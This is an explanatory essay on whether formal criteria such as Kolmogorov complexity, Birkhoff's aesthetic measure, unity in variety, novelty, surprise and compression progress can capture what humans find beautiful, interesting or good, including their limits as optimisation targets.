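# Whether simple formal criteria can capture what humans value

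## What a formal criterion of value is

A formal criterion of value is a rule that scores things by their structure rather than by what they are about. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed such rules for judging what is beautiful, interesting and, occasionally, good. The main candidates are unity in variety (many different parts that form a coherent whole), novelty, compressibility (how much a thing's regularities shorten its description) and compression progress (how many bits an observer saves by learning a regularity). Their proponents offer them for open-ended questions, such as what to explore, what to make and how to live.

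Suppose a small foundation can fund only one of three research projects. The first would record every beetle in a single valley, the second would try to decipher a script that nobody can read, and the third would compute several trillion more digits of π. The trustees would ordinarily argue about who would benefit, how good each team is, and what the valley will look like in ten years. To decide by formula, they would instead write down everything their experts know as one long string of 0s and 1s and estimate what each project would add. They would then estimate how many bits they could save in recording the whole once somebody had understood the results, and fund the project that saved the most.

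The script would probably score highest, since a decipherment turns thousands of unexplained signs into words that recur and obey a grammar. The digits of π would score close to zero, because a short program already generates every one of them. The trustees may well like this ranking, but the score does not depend on whether anybody cares about the script or whether the beetles are about to die out. The score is also hard to use in practice because, as *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) stresses, the usual measures count what a learner has gained after it has spent the effort of learning, and the trustees have to choose before that.

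### Formal and simple

A criterion of value is formal if it depends only on structure. Swapping the words "rescue" and "drown" throughout a novel would change the moral character of many of its characters, but it would barely change a formal score, because the new version can be described as the original plus one short instruction.

A rule is simple if it can be stated briefly with everything it relies on written out. "Maximise pleasure" is simple only if pleasure can also be defined briefly. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, likewise measures a goal's simplicity by how much data a machine would need to contain to pursue it without looking at humans again. A simple rule need not favour simple things; for example, "Prefer whatever is hardest to compress" favours random noise.

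### Three strings of a million bits

Most of the criteria in this field rest on description length, the number of bits an observer needs to record something, given what the observer already knows. The idealised version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object and then stops. Written out, with U a fixed general-purpose computer, p a program and |p| its length in bits:

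K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, trace the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Three strings, each a million bits long, illustrate it.

The program "print 01 half a million times" produces a string of a million alternating 0s and 1s. The instruction to print and repeat has a fixed size, and the number of repetitions takes about 20 bits, since 2 to the power 20 is roughly a million. The program for a string ten times as long would need only three or four more bits.

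Another string records a million tosses of a fair coin. The shortest program that outputs such a string is almost always about as long as the string itself. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each outputs at most one string, so most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, the share of strings that a program can shorten by more than k bits is less than 2^−k. Fewer than one in a million of these million-bit strings can therefore be shortened by more than 20 bits.

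The last string is the first million binary digits of π. It looks as patternless as the coin tosses. But a program of fixed size can compute the digits of π one after another, and specifying where to stop again takes only about 20 bits. By Kolmogorov's measure, the π string is therefore about as simple as the monotonous alternation and far simpler than the coin tosses.

People sort the strings differently. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, used nearly the same trio, with strings of about 40 digits, and remarked that the "human-compressor" does not detect the regularity of π. They built a small programming language from operations that people plausibly perform in their heads, such as printing and repeating, and deliberately left it too weak to compute π. When participants with a good understanding of randomness tried to produce random strings, the results were simpler in this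 language than strings from a computer's random-number generator, and became simpler still as the participants tired. A description length suited to human abilities can therefore capture something real about people, but it is a different quantity from Kolmogorov's, and nobody could have derived the weak language from the formula for K.

### The observer in the formula

The length of a string's description depends on the observer, most obviously on what the observer already knows. The π string has a much shorter description for somebody who knows what it is than for somebody who doesn't. Description length also depends on the observer's language. In a language with a single symbol for a particular run of coin tosses, that run has a description one symbol long.

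Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity answer the worry about language with the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, it is possible to write a translator from one to the other, so the shortest program for any string in the first language can exceed the shortest in the second by at most the translator's length. A translator of a few thousand bits makes little difference for a million bits of data, but it may be longer than a sixteen-bar tune. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that the theory applies only to strings of increasing length, so the exact complexity of one short string means little. Much of what people judge beautiful or dull is short in this sense.

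Whether an observer can find a short description of data also depends on the observer's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long stream of bits. The stream has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the key and the generator together reproduce it. But cryptographers conjecture, without proof, that some generators are so strong that no observer who lacks the key can tell the stream from coin tosses in any realistic time. Such an observer could not find the short description.

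Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist behind the theory of compression progress, accounts for all this from the start. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he holds that any objective theory of good art must take the observer as a parameter. That seems right, but it makes the criterion more complex in a way that is easy to miss. A formula that includes "the number of bits a typical adult needs" depends on a specification of a typical adult, which would be long.

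### Why nobody can compute it in general

Even with the language fixed, no program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose such a program existed and was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, could use it to compute the complexity of each string in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. Such strings exist, by the counting argument, but by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print one. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) sets out a proof of the stronger result that no program can return the correct complexity for every string in any infinite collection.

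People can approximate the true value from above. They run every program up to a certain length for a limited time, note the length of the shortest one that has printed the string, and then allow more time. This estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell in general whether it has.

In practice, researchers compress the data with an ordinary file compressor such as gzip and use the size of the compressed file as their estimate. Vitányi acknowledges that this assumes natural data contain mostly the regularities a good compressor catches and no elaborate mathematical constructions like π. The assumption fails completely on the π string, where the compressed file would be about as long as the original. File size is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity of interest. Every criterion in this family that anyone has run on data relies on such a proxy,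 and choosing a compressor amounts to choosing an observer.

### Three claims about one formula

Someone who proposes a formal criterion of value may be making any of three claims. The descriptive claim is that the criterion predicts what people find interesting. The welfare claim is that it measures how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The safety claim is that it would make a good optimisation target, a quantity that a system is built or trained to maximise.

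Writers easily move from one of these to another. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) uses his principle to explain what motivates infants, mathematicians, artists and comedians, and in the same framework tells designers of artificial agents to maximise it. On welfare he limits his claim, setting aside the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the beauty of a song that recalls a first kiss as matters his account does not address. The Arbital entry presents his work, as a warning, as an attempt to reduce all human value to the compression of sensory information, but the 2008 paper claims less than that, at least about human beings.

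The descriptive claim can hold where the welfare claim fails. In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools (2021) showed people a vase of twenty red and blue marbles, from which a computer would draw one. Each colour was worth a gain or a loss of 10 to 90 cents. Their formula was the variance of the outcome, which is the average squared distance from the expected value. With ten marbles of each colour, prizes of 40 and 60 cents and prizes of 10 and 90 cents are both worth 50 cents on average, but the first pair has a variance of 100 and the second 1,600. One group of 34 people rated how curious they were about the result, and another 34 rated how happy they were that the lottery would take place. As variance rose, curiosity increased for both gains and losses, while happiness fell slightly.

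This result is modest, since rating one's happiness about a few cents is very different from judging a life, and a plain dislike of risk might explain the drop. Still, the formula describes curiosity well, while happiness falls slightly as the formula's value rises. People will also give up time to satisfy this kind of curiosity. *Curiosity or savouring?* reports experiments in which participants did so to see the outcomes of uncertain lotteries, though the information was of no use to them.

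*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes a harsher case. Participants who were supposed to be entertaining themselves with their own thoughts had a device that delivered electric shocks. A large majority of those who had a choice of shocks tried all four types, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in the study that let them sample each intensity beforehand, as one would expect if curiosity was part of the motive. A defender of the welfare claim could reply that satisfying the curiosity was worth the pain. Perhaps it was, but the defender would have to argue for that separately, because the fact that the shocks were interesting doesn't show that they were worth the pain.

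The safety claim fails even more easily, because a description only has to fit things that already exist, while a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose the compressed size of the recordings in a concert repertoire correlated fairly well with how long listeners stayed interested. A machine told to make a recording with the largest possible compressed size would produce white noise, the audio equivalent of the coin tosses.

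Social media offers a real case, though the quantity there is a measure of behaviour and not of structure. Twitter's ranking algorithm in 2023 worked from predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. As a proxy for what holds attention this was reasonable: experiments at the company had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with a chronological one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two timelines for 806 users. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. (They did report feeling happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the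 harm was not uniform.)

### What people hope to gain

People want a formula for value mainly because it might apply to unfamiliar cases. Arbital's entry, which denies that value has a simple core, explains this hope well by comparison with factual reasoning. Natural selection shaped humans to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and humans later worked out the motions of the planets, because the same few principles (prefer simpler hypotheses, and prefer those that match the evidence) work for both. If value had a core like that, someone who got it right on familiar cases could trust it on cases nobody has met.

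A list of human goods gives little guidance about an octopus or an artificial mind. A criterion that includes the observer as a variable might help, because the rule stays the same while its verdicts vary with the observer. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021), a paper on a program that designs spaceships, makes clear that Schmidhuber's theory covers humans, other animals and artificial agents.

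The most practical motive for seeking a formal criterion is to build machines that improve themselves. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider systems that do this by generating new problems and learning from them. They argue that for open-ended progress, such a system cannot depend on people to filter the problems and needs its own way to identify what is learnable but not yet learned. A language model trained on human text could judge the problems, but they doubt that this would be enough, because a problem that would teach a human something may teach the machine nothing. Their argument is about what helps a machine learn, so it could be sound even if the descriptive, welfare and safety claims were all false.

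### What would count as success

The descriptive claim succeeds if the formula predicts the ratings and choices of people whose data were not used to build it, and does so better than cruder measures such as size or familiarity. The researcher has to fix the observer, including its description language, in advance, because almost any pattern of preferences can be made to fit afterwards if the language can be chosen freely.

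For the welfare claim to be true, the criterion must do more than predict ratings well. Lives with equal scores must be equally good for the people who live them, however much the lives differ in other ways, and a gain in score must be a gain in welfare. The test is whether people would still accept this after working through the awkward cases and revising their principles and particular judgements until the two agree, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The criterion could also succeed in a weaker sense, by measuring one ingredient of a good life among several.

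A good average record does very little to support the safety claim, which depends on the outcome that scores highest after a capable system has searched hard for it. Arbital's entry suggests a usable standard. The goal should have a short specification that people can reliably know to be right before they run the system, and pursuing it should achieve enough of what is possible. Even a true welfare criterion could fall short of this standard. If the criterion rests on description length, the system would maximise the output of some particular compressor, and nobody can measure how far that output is from the real quantity.

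## Unity in variety as a measure of beauty and goodness

The idea that good things combine order with variety is centuries older than the theory of description length. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz used it in his 1686 *Discourse on metaphysics* to explain why God created this world. He argued that God chose the world that is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". Hypotheses here are roughly the laws of nature, and phenomena are what people observe when the laws operate.

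Leibniz required simplicity as well as order because every possible world obeys some rule. In the same passage, which *Principles of Metaphysical Certainty* (2025) reprints, he points out that some formula will generate a line through any set of points, or even the outline of anybody's face. But when a rule is extremely complex, whatever follows it passes for random. Kolmogorov's theory treats coin tosses in much the same way.

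Simplicity alone would favour an empty world, and richness alone might favour one in which every event had its own law. Leibniz wants both, but he does not say how much of one is worth giving up for more of the other. A set of teaching notes, *Leibniz*, explains the passage through his comparison of God to an architect, who balances efficient construction against a complete and beautiful building. But the *Lecture Supplement on Leibniz' Discourse and Monadology* cites David Blumenfeld, who finds Leibniz insisting that the richness of things is unsurpassable, which does not sound like a compromise. Without a rule for weighing simplicity against richness, the formula can rank two worlds only when one is at least as simple and at least as rich as the other.

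Francis Hutcheson's *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) applied the idea to geometrical figures and gave it a roughly arithmetical form. *Uniformity amidst variety* (2013) quotes his claim that beauty is in a "compound Ratio of Uniformity and Variety". For him, if two bodies are equally uniform, the more varied one is more beautiful, and if they are equally varied, the more uniform one is. In the mathematics of the time, a compound ratio was a product, so in modern notation beauty = uniformity × variety. Hutcheson claimed only that this held "pretty generally", and he set aside grandeur, novelty and sanctity as agreeable for other reasons.

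Hutcheson also had to decide what to count as variety, and he chose the number of sides. *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons* objects that eight identical sides are hardly more diverse than four. A rectangle has sides of different lengths, but Hutcheson gives it no credit for this and treats it only as less uniform than a square. A few decades later, Edmund Burke doubted that regularity caused beauty at all. In *A philosophical enquiry into the origin of our ideas of the sublime*, he observes that a rose stays beautiful from an angle that hides the regular arrangement of its petals, and is even more beautiful in bud.

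### Birkhoff's ratio

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff tried to remove the vagueness in *Aesthetic Measure* (1933). As Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, explains, he thought that looking at an object takes an effort of attention, which grows with the object's complexity, C. A feeling of value rewards the effort, and the viewer realises that the object has a certain order, O. The aesthetic measure is the return on the effort:

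M = O/C

Order is a sum of points for features such as symmetry, repetition and balance, minus points for features such as clutter and ambiguity. Birkhoff left out what an object is for and what it reminds people of, so his criterion is strictly formal. For polygons he set O = V + E + R + HV − F and defined C as the number of distinct straight lines containing the edges. The scores for an upright square and for a regular six-pointed star standing on one point are as follows.

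| Quantity | What it scores | Square | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Mirror symmetry about a vertical axis (0 or 1) | 1 | 1 |
| E | Visual balance (−1, 0 or 1) | 1 | 1 |
| R | Rotational symmetry (0 to 3) | 2 | 3 |
| HV | Fit to a grid of horizontal and vertical lines (0 to 2) | 2 | 1 |
| F | Unsatisfactory features, such as very narrow angles (0 to 2) | 0 | 0 |
| O | V + E + R + HV − F | 6 | 6 |
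| C | Number of lines containing the edges | 4 | 6 |
| M | O/C | 1.5 | 1 |

The square gets 2 for rotation because four quarter-turns bring it back to where it started, and Birkhoff halves that number. It gets the full 2 points for HV because all its edges run along a horizontal and vertical grid. The star scores one point more than the square for rotation but one less for HV, so the two have the same amount of order. The star's twelve edges lie on six lines, compared with the square's four, so it takes 50% more effort to view.

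No polygon scores higher than the upright square. O can't exceed 7, so a figure with five or more lines scores at most 1.4, and the best triangle scores 7/6. Tilting the square onto one corner lowers HV by a point and M to 1.25. Birkhoff noted that the square's supremacy follows as a "theorem", and warned that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

The formula M = O/C is short, but applying it requires many rules. F alone depends on seven conditions. One penalises angles of less than 20 degrees, and another penalises any two corners closer together than a tenth of the greatest distance between corners. Birkhoff also needed separate definitions of O and C for vases, music and poetry. For vases, he counted how often certain distances on the outline stood in a ratio of 1:1 or 1:2. Futility Closet's *Graceful Figures* (2011) lists scores of 0.80 for a Ming jar and 0.83 for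 the opening of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan", neither of which could be calculated from the formula alone.

### How the ratio fared against people's ratings

Birkhoff checked his scores mainly against his own taste. When psychologists compared the scores with other people's ratings, the correlations were usually positive but low. In the largest test of the polygons, Eysenck and Castle (1970) collected ratings from more than 1,100 people. The correlation with M was 0.28 among art students and 0.04 among people without training in art. Even among the art students, the formula accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings.

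Eysenck had already proposed a rival. In 1941 he asked seven men and seven women to rank a selection of Birkhoff's polygons, looked for the features that went with a high rank, and fitted a formula with twelve terms. It accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in preference, and did as well with new participants and other polygons. The terms for symmetry counted in a figure's favour, as Birkhoff would have expected. The terms for complexity mostly did too, when by Birkhoff's theory they should have counted against it. Eysenck therefore suggested multiplying where Birkhoff had divided:

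M = O × C

Multiplying Birkhoff's own scores for O and C gives the square 24 and the star 36, which reverses their order. In 1968 Eysenck had 160 industrial apprentices rank all 90 of Birkhoff's polygons, and their rankings correlated positively with the ratio, but not to a statistically significant degree. His evidence that the product predicts preference much better than the ratio came from his analysis of ratings for other geometrical designs. By then he had redefined O and C to suit polygons, and he thought researchers would have to find the right elements for every other kind of object by experiment. The product is also the same as Hutcheson's compound ratio. It can't hold without limit, because a pattern's score would keep rising as the pattern grew more complex, as long as its order was maintained. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne later predicted that liking peaks at moderate complexity.

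Birkhoff's M predicted people's liking for vases no better than it did for polygons. Hübner and Ufken (2023), in *On the beauty of vases*, drew 25 simple vases that differed in width and in the curve of their sides, and asked 60 people how much they liked each one. The correlation between M and the average rating was 0.20, well within the range of chance for 25 vases. M took only two values across the whole set, which limited how closely it could match the ratings. A version that gives partial credit for near misses reached 0.48. A model fitted directly to the ratings, using width and curvature, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. That figure is inflated because the model had eight adjustable terms for 25 data points, but it shows that these people's tastes were regular enough for a better formula to capture.

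Birkhoff's defenders can say that these experiments measured the wrong thing. Douchová reports Harold McWhinnie's argument, from a 1968 review, that the psychologists recorded what people preferred, while Birkhoff was trying to isolate the formal part of an aesthetic judgement. People may well prefer a shape because it reminds them of something, and that would hide a real effect of form. The reply is fair, but it gives up the claim that Birkhoff's formula describes people's overall preferences, and Birkhoff offered no other way to test whether his points for symmetry and balance were the right ones. Douchová also reports the objection that dividing by complexity measures how efficiently an object pleases, so an object with a high score may still please very little.

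### From beauty to value

Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), extended the old idea of unity in variety from beauty to value of every kind. He identified a thing's intrinsic value, the value it has in itself, with its degree of organic unity. This rises with the diversity of the parts and with how tightly they are unified, so a living body has more of it than a heap of stones. Nozick gave no procedure for measuring either diversity or unity. A 2021 summary on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions* calls his defence of the theory almost too sketchy to criticise.

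Thomas Hurka, a philosopher at Toronto, applies formal measures more narrowly, to grade knowledge and achievement. He set them out in *Perfectionism* (1993) and revised them in a series of lectures at Oxford (Hurka 2024). One measure is extent, the range of objects, times and places that a belief or goal covers. A law of motion scores higher than a fact about one lawn. The other is position in a hierarchy, which depends on how many further truths a person has used the belief to explain, or how many lesser goals the person has achieved as means to the main one.

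Suppose two women each dig a ditch. One does it because she feels like digging that day, and the other wants to drain a field and plant an orchard that her village can harvest long after her death. The second woman's goal involves more people and more years, and it combines the digging with grafting, fencing and a dozen other tasks. If she succeeds, hers is the greater achievement on both measures, regardless of how much one values orchards.

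Hurka's measures still rely on some judgements of value. Anyone who knows one truth knows infinitely many trivial variants of it, so Hurka sorts truths into kinds and counts the kinds, and he accepts that nature does not determine how to sort them. He also caps the value of extent, because otherwise a single scientific law would be worth vastly more than any particular fact, but he does not specify the cap.

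### Cruelty, games and pleasure

A government campaign to starve a province would score well on both philosophers' criteria. Thousands of officials would work toward one aim for years, using ledgers, checkpoints and grain trains. The campaign would be diverse, tightly unified, wide in extent and deep in hierarchy.

A defender of Nozick can reply that famine destroys far more organic unity, in bodies, families and towns, than the operation creates. That is probably true of most atrocities, but the reply makes the verdict depend on total unity, so a small enough cruelty within a sufficiently unified organisation would count as good on balance. The reply also gives the wrong reason why famine is bad, since hunger is bad for the hungry even when it leaves their lives as unified as before.

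Hurka has a better reply, because he never claimed that achievement was the only good. According to Joseph Moore's (2024) summary of the lectures, Hurka holds that achieving an evil goal can be as great an achievement as achieving a good one, and that the moral difference lies in the motives and effects. The suffering can then outweigh the achievement many times over. But if two famines involve equal suffering and equal malice, Hurka's measures make a superbly run one better in one respect than a clumsy one, and many people would deny that it is better in any respect. He could answer that such careful planning shows deeper malice, but that answer relies on the plan's content.

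Hurka's account handles games more easily. A chess player may sacrifice a knight to open a file, so that a rook can come up and force mate, though the mate matters to nobody outside the game. Hurka accepts that winning a game can be as valuable an achievement as reaching a morally good goal, and he attributes the extra worth of a cure for cancer to its effects. This fits people's admiration for grandmasters. It is less convincing for someone who invents an intricate procedure for sorting gravel and follows it alone for thirty years, because that work could have the same structure as a chess career. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) grounds the value in effort instead, but sorting the gravel could also be hard work.

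Simple pleasures raise the opposite problem. An hour of dozing in the sun has few parts to unify, so Nozick's measure gives it almost no value. A dull toothache may be just as simple in structure, and no obvious formal difference makes the pleasure good and the toothache bad. A defender of Nozick might say that the pleasure matters because it belongs to a person, and people are highly unified, but the toothache belongs to a person too.

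Hurka can again treat pleasure as a separate good. In *Value theory* (2014), he argues that a theory should unify values where it can, but not "at the expense of intuitive credibility", and he doubts that they all reduce to one. This lets him count the sunny hour as good, but only by giving up the hope that a formal measure could cover all of value.

### Moore's organic wholes

Nozick's "organic unity" is easy to confuse with G. E. Moore's. Nozick means a quantity that makes things valuable, while Moore means a principle about how values combine. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. His best-known example is the appreciation of something beautiful. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness as such has little value either, but together they make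 something very good.

A formal criterion can be consistent with Moore's principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Eysenck's product, for example, is calculated from structure and doesn't add up the values of the parts. Moore's examples of evil are a stronger objection. Pleasure may be good by itself, but he thought that pleasure in another person's pain makes the whole worse. Delight at a neighbour's recovery and delight at a neighbour's injury can have the same structure, so a rule based only on structure can't distinguish them.

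Hurka applies Moore's principle more systematically. On his account, knowledge is worth more than a true belief and a justified belief taken separately, because the facts that make the belief true also help explain why it is justified. Similarly, in an achievement, the person's competence helps explain the success. The rule for combining these parts is short and general, but it relies on someone first recognising truth, justification, competence and success as good.

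## Novelty, surprise and compression progress as measures of interest

Birkhoff's formula gives the upright square a score of 1.5 no matter how many times someone has seen it. But people's interest in a thing usually changes as they get to know it. Since about 1990, machine learning researchers have proposed criteria whose scores also change, because they depend on what happens when a particular learner encounters the object. The learner is typically a reinforcement learning agent, a program that tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. Outside rewards are often too rare to learn from, so designers add an intrinsic reward for exploring, and they need a formula for it.

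The main formulas can be ordered so that each fixes a fault in the one before. This differs slightly from the historical order, since learning progress dates from 1991 and information gain from 1995. The three strings of a million bits (alternating 0s and 1s, coin tosses and the digits of π) show where the formulas differ.

### Rarity and difference

The simplest rule rewards whatever the learner has met least often. If N(x) counts its meetings with x, including the present one, a common version is

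interest = 1/√N(x)

The learner receives 1 for the first encounter, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. This measure works in a small maze, where an agent can visit every room many times. It doesn't rank the three strings, because the learner has never seen any of them.

Ranking the strings requires dividing them into pieces, say of 20 digits. The alternation is then the same piece repeated 50,000 times. There are about a million possible pieces, so nearly every piece of the coin tosses is new when it appears, and the same is true of π. The count now ranks those two strings above the alternation but gives them about the same score. With one-digit pieces, all three would score the same again. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that once there are more possible objects than a learner can ever meet, a rarity score depends completely on how someone has grouped them.

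Novelty search replaces the count with a distance. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used it to evolve neural networks that control robots. An evolutionary algorithm normally keeps the candidates that come closest to a goal and makes random variations on them. But the way to a goal often leads away from it at first. Lehman and Stanley's example is the Chinese finger trap, which people can escape only by pushing their fingers further in. Similarly, a robot rewarded for being near the exit of a maze can get stuck in a dead end just behind the exit wall.

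Lehman and Stanley therefore ignored the goal and kept the candidates that behaved least like the others. Their measure, which the student paper *NOVELEAT* writes out, is the average distance from a behaviour x to the k most similar behaviours on record, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

In the maze, a robot's behaviour was defined as the place where it ended up. Novelty search reached the exit after significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In harder mazes, the goal-directed search almost always failed, while novelty search nearly always succeeded. Novelty search also produced two-legged walkers that got further than walkers evolved to walk far. Lehman and Stanley's explanation is that the number of simple behaviours is limited, so a search that has used them up must move on to complex ones.

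These results were striking in 2011, but they are about how to search. The experimenters still judged novelty search by whether the robot got out, and they did not claim that an unusual route had value in itself. They also said the method was not a panacea, and *NOVELEAT* reports that it is ineffective in large search spaces.

Human judgement also enters through the choice of distance, because the formula for ρ does not favour any of the following three over the others. If the distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ, the three strings are each about half a million apart, so they are equally novel. If it is the difference in how many 1s they contain, the three strings are nearly identical. If it is the difference in the size of their compressed files, the alternation stands out.

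### Surprise and the noisy TV

A learner that predicts what it will observe doesn't need a hand-picked distance, because its own model determines what is unexpected. If the model gave an observation x the probability p(x), then

surprise = −log₂ p(x)

A digit to which the model gave a 50 per cent probability carries 1 bit of surprise, and one it predicted with 99 per cent confidence carries about 0.01 bits. Schmidhuber's first curious system, from 1990, similarly rewarded a controller in proportion to a predictor's errors, on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its errors were large.

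Surprise falls to almost nothing after a few digits of the alternation, but stays at 1 bit per digit forever on the coin tosses. The digits of π stay just as surprising, since a learner that looks only for statistical patterns can't predict them better than by guessing. A rule that rewards surprise therefore gives the coin tosses and π the highest scores.

An agent that seeks surprise will stop exploring and watch if it comes across a television showing random noise, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that even with a perfect model of the environment, the expected reward for a random event is its entropy, or average surprise. A television that jumps at random between 1,024 equally likely channels therefore gives the agent a reward of 10 bits every time it presses the button. The experimenters tested this by putting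 a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives leaves moving in a breeze as an example of natural noise that an agent could watch indefinitely to no purpose. Its remedy was to predict only those features of a scene that the agent can control or that can affect it, which excludes the leaves. But according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this remedy failed when the agent had a remote control for a television, because the agent's own actions then caused the noise. Other remedies work only for some televisions. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes one that would cope with a screen flipping between a few preset images, but could leave an agent stuck forever in front of a screen that keeps showing new images.

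*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with learning, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with infinite data. Surprise measures the sum of the two, but a measure of interest should presumably reward only reductions in epistemic uncertainty.

### Information gain

One way to do this is to score the change in the learner's beliefs. If p(h) is the learner's probability for a hypothesis h before it observes x, and p(h|x) is the probability afterwards, then

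information gain = Σ p(h|x) log₂ [p(h|x) / p(h)]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old. It is zero if the observation leaves the beliefs where they were.

Suppose a learner starts out thinking that a string is equally likely to alternate strictly, starting with 0, or to come from a fair coin. Each digit that fits the alternation doubles the odds in its favour. After ten digits the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the learner's beliefs are almost 1 bit away from where they started. If the string comes from the coin, the first digit that breaks the pattern makes the learner certain of that, which is also a gain of 1 bit. The rest of the million tosses then add nothing.

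The digits of π give the same result as the coin tosses unless π is among the learner's hypotheses. If the learner gave π a probability of one in a thousand, about 30 digits would make it nearly certain, for a gain of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A learner seeking information gain would then choose π. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, uses π to show the limits of the system he and two colleagues built on this principle in 1995. The system considered only statistical patterns, so it could never have discovered that the digits were those of π.

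Information gain is also a flawed measure of interest, because it rewards collecting arbitrary facts. Someone who has no idea of a stranger's seven-digit telephone number gains about 23 bits by looking it up. A directory with 100,000 entries therefore offers more than two million bits, yet hardly anyone finds a telephone directory interesting.

### Learning progress

Learning progress is the improvement in a learner's performance. If E is the error that a model makes on some task, then

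learning progress = E(old model) − E(new model)

In Schmidhuber's example, an agent can open red boxes, which each contain a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, which contain white noise. The agent's errors start high for both but fall only for the red boxes, so it maximises its reward by always opening the next red box. The telephone directory scores close to zero if the task is to predict the next number, because the numbers already read don't help to predict it.

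This quantity is hard to measure. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues objected that comparing the learner just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance. Schmidhuber replied that in his 1991 system the small changes caused by noise cancel out over time.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several rewards in a world where some cells are predictable and others are noisy. An agent rewarded for a one-step version of learning progress went to the predictable region only 14.6 per cent of the time early in training and 32.2 per cent late. After 35,000 steps its average error was 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error did worse than both. The paper promotes its own method, which reached an error of 3.0 more than 21,000 steps before one-step learning progress did. It does not claim that random movement is better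 in general, but the result favours Oudeyer's worry over Schmidhuber's reply, at least for measurements based on one sample.

Even perfectly measured learning progress can differ from what people find interesting. A large neural network trained repeatedly on the same million coin tosses can eventually memorise them. Its error falls from 1 bit per toss to zero, which amounts to a million bits of learning progress on pure noise.

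### Compression progress

Compression progress closes this gap by counting the size of the model. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits needed to record a history h with a compressor p, including the bits that describe p. A network that has memorised the coin tosses saves a million bits on the data, but describing the network takes about a million bits more, so there is no progress. Memorising a telephone directory yields no progress for the same reason.

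Schmidhuber built a theory of beauty and interest on this quantity. For an observer in state O(t) at time t, the beauty of some data D is the negative of the number of bits that the observer needs to record D:

B(D, O(t)) = −(bits that O(t) needs to record D)

(One passage of the 2008 paper leaves out the minus sign, which would make the most complicated faces the most beautiful. Its examples require the sign, and the 2010 paper includes it.) The interestingness of the data is the rate at which its beauty changes:

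I(D, O(t)) = ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

For a learner that works in steps, p(t) is the compressor at step t, and the reward for the next step is the number of bits that the improved compressor saves:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h)

Here h is the whole history up to step t+1. The old and new compressors have to compress the same history, since otherwise an agent could earn a reward just by moving on to simpler data.

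Suppose an observer's history consists of a million digits of π, and a program for computing π takes 2,000 bits. The bits for the digits are those the observer still has to record once it has the program.

| Stage | Bits for the rule | Bits for the digits | C | Beauty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the formula | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | none yet |
| On learning the formula | 2,000 | 20 | 2,020 | −2,020 | 997,980 |
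| A week later | 2,000 | 20 | 2,020 | −2,020 | 0 |
| After a second million digits | 2,000 | 21 | 2,021 | −2,021 | 0 |

Before the observer learns the formula, the string is as ugly as the coin tosses. While the observer is learning it, the string is extremely interesting. Afterwards the string is beautiful but boring, and more digits don't make it interesting again, because the observer's compressor can already generate them. The coin tosses always take a million bits to encode, so they never become interesting.

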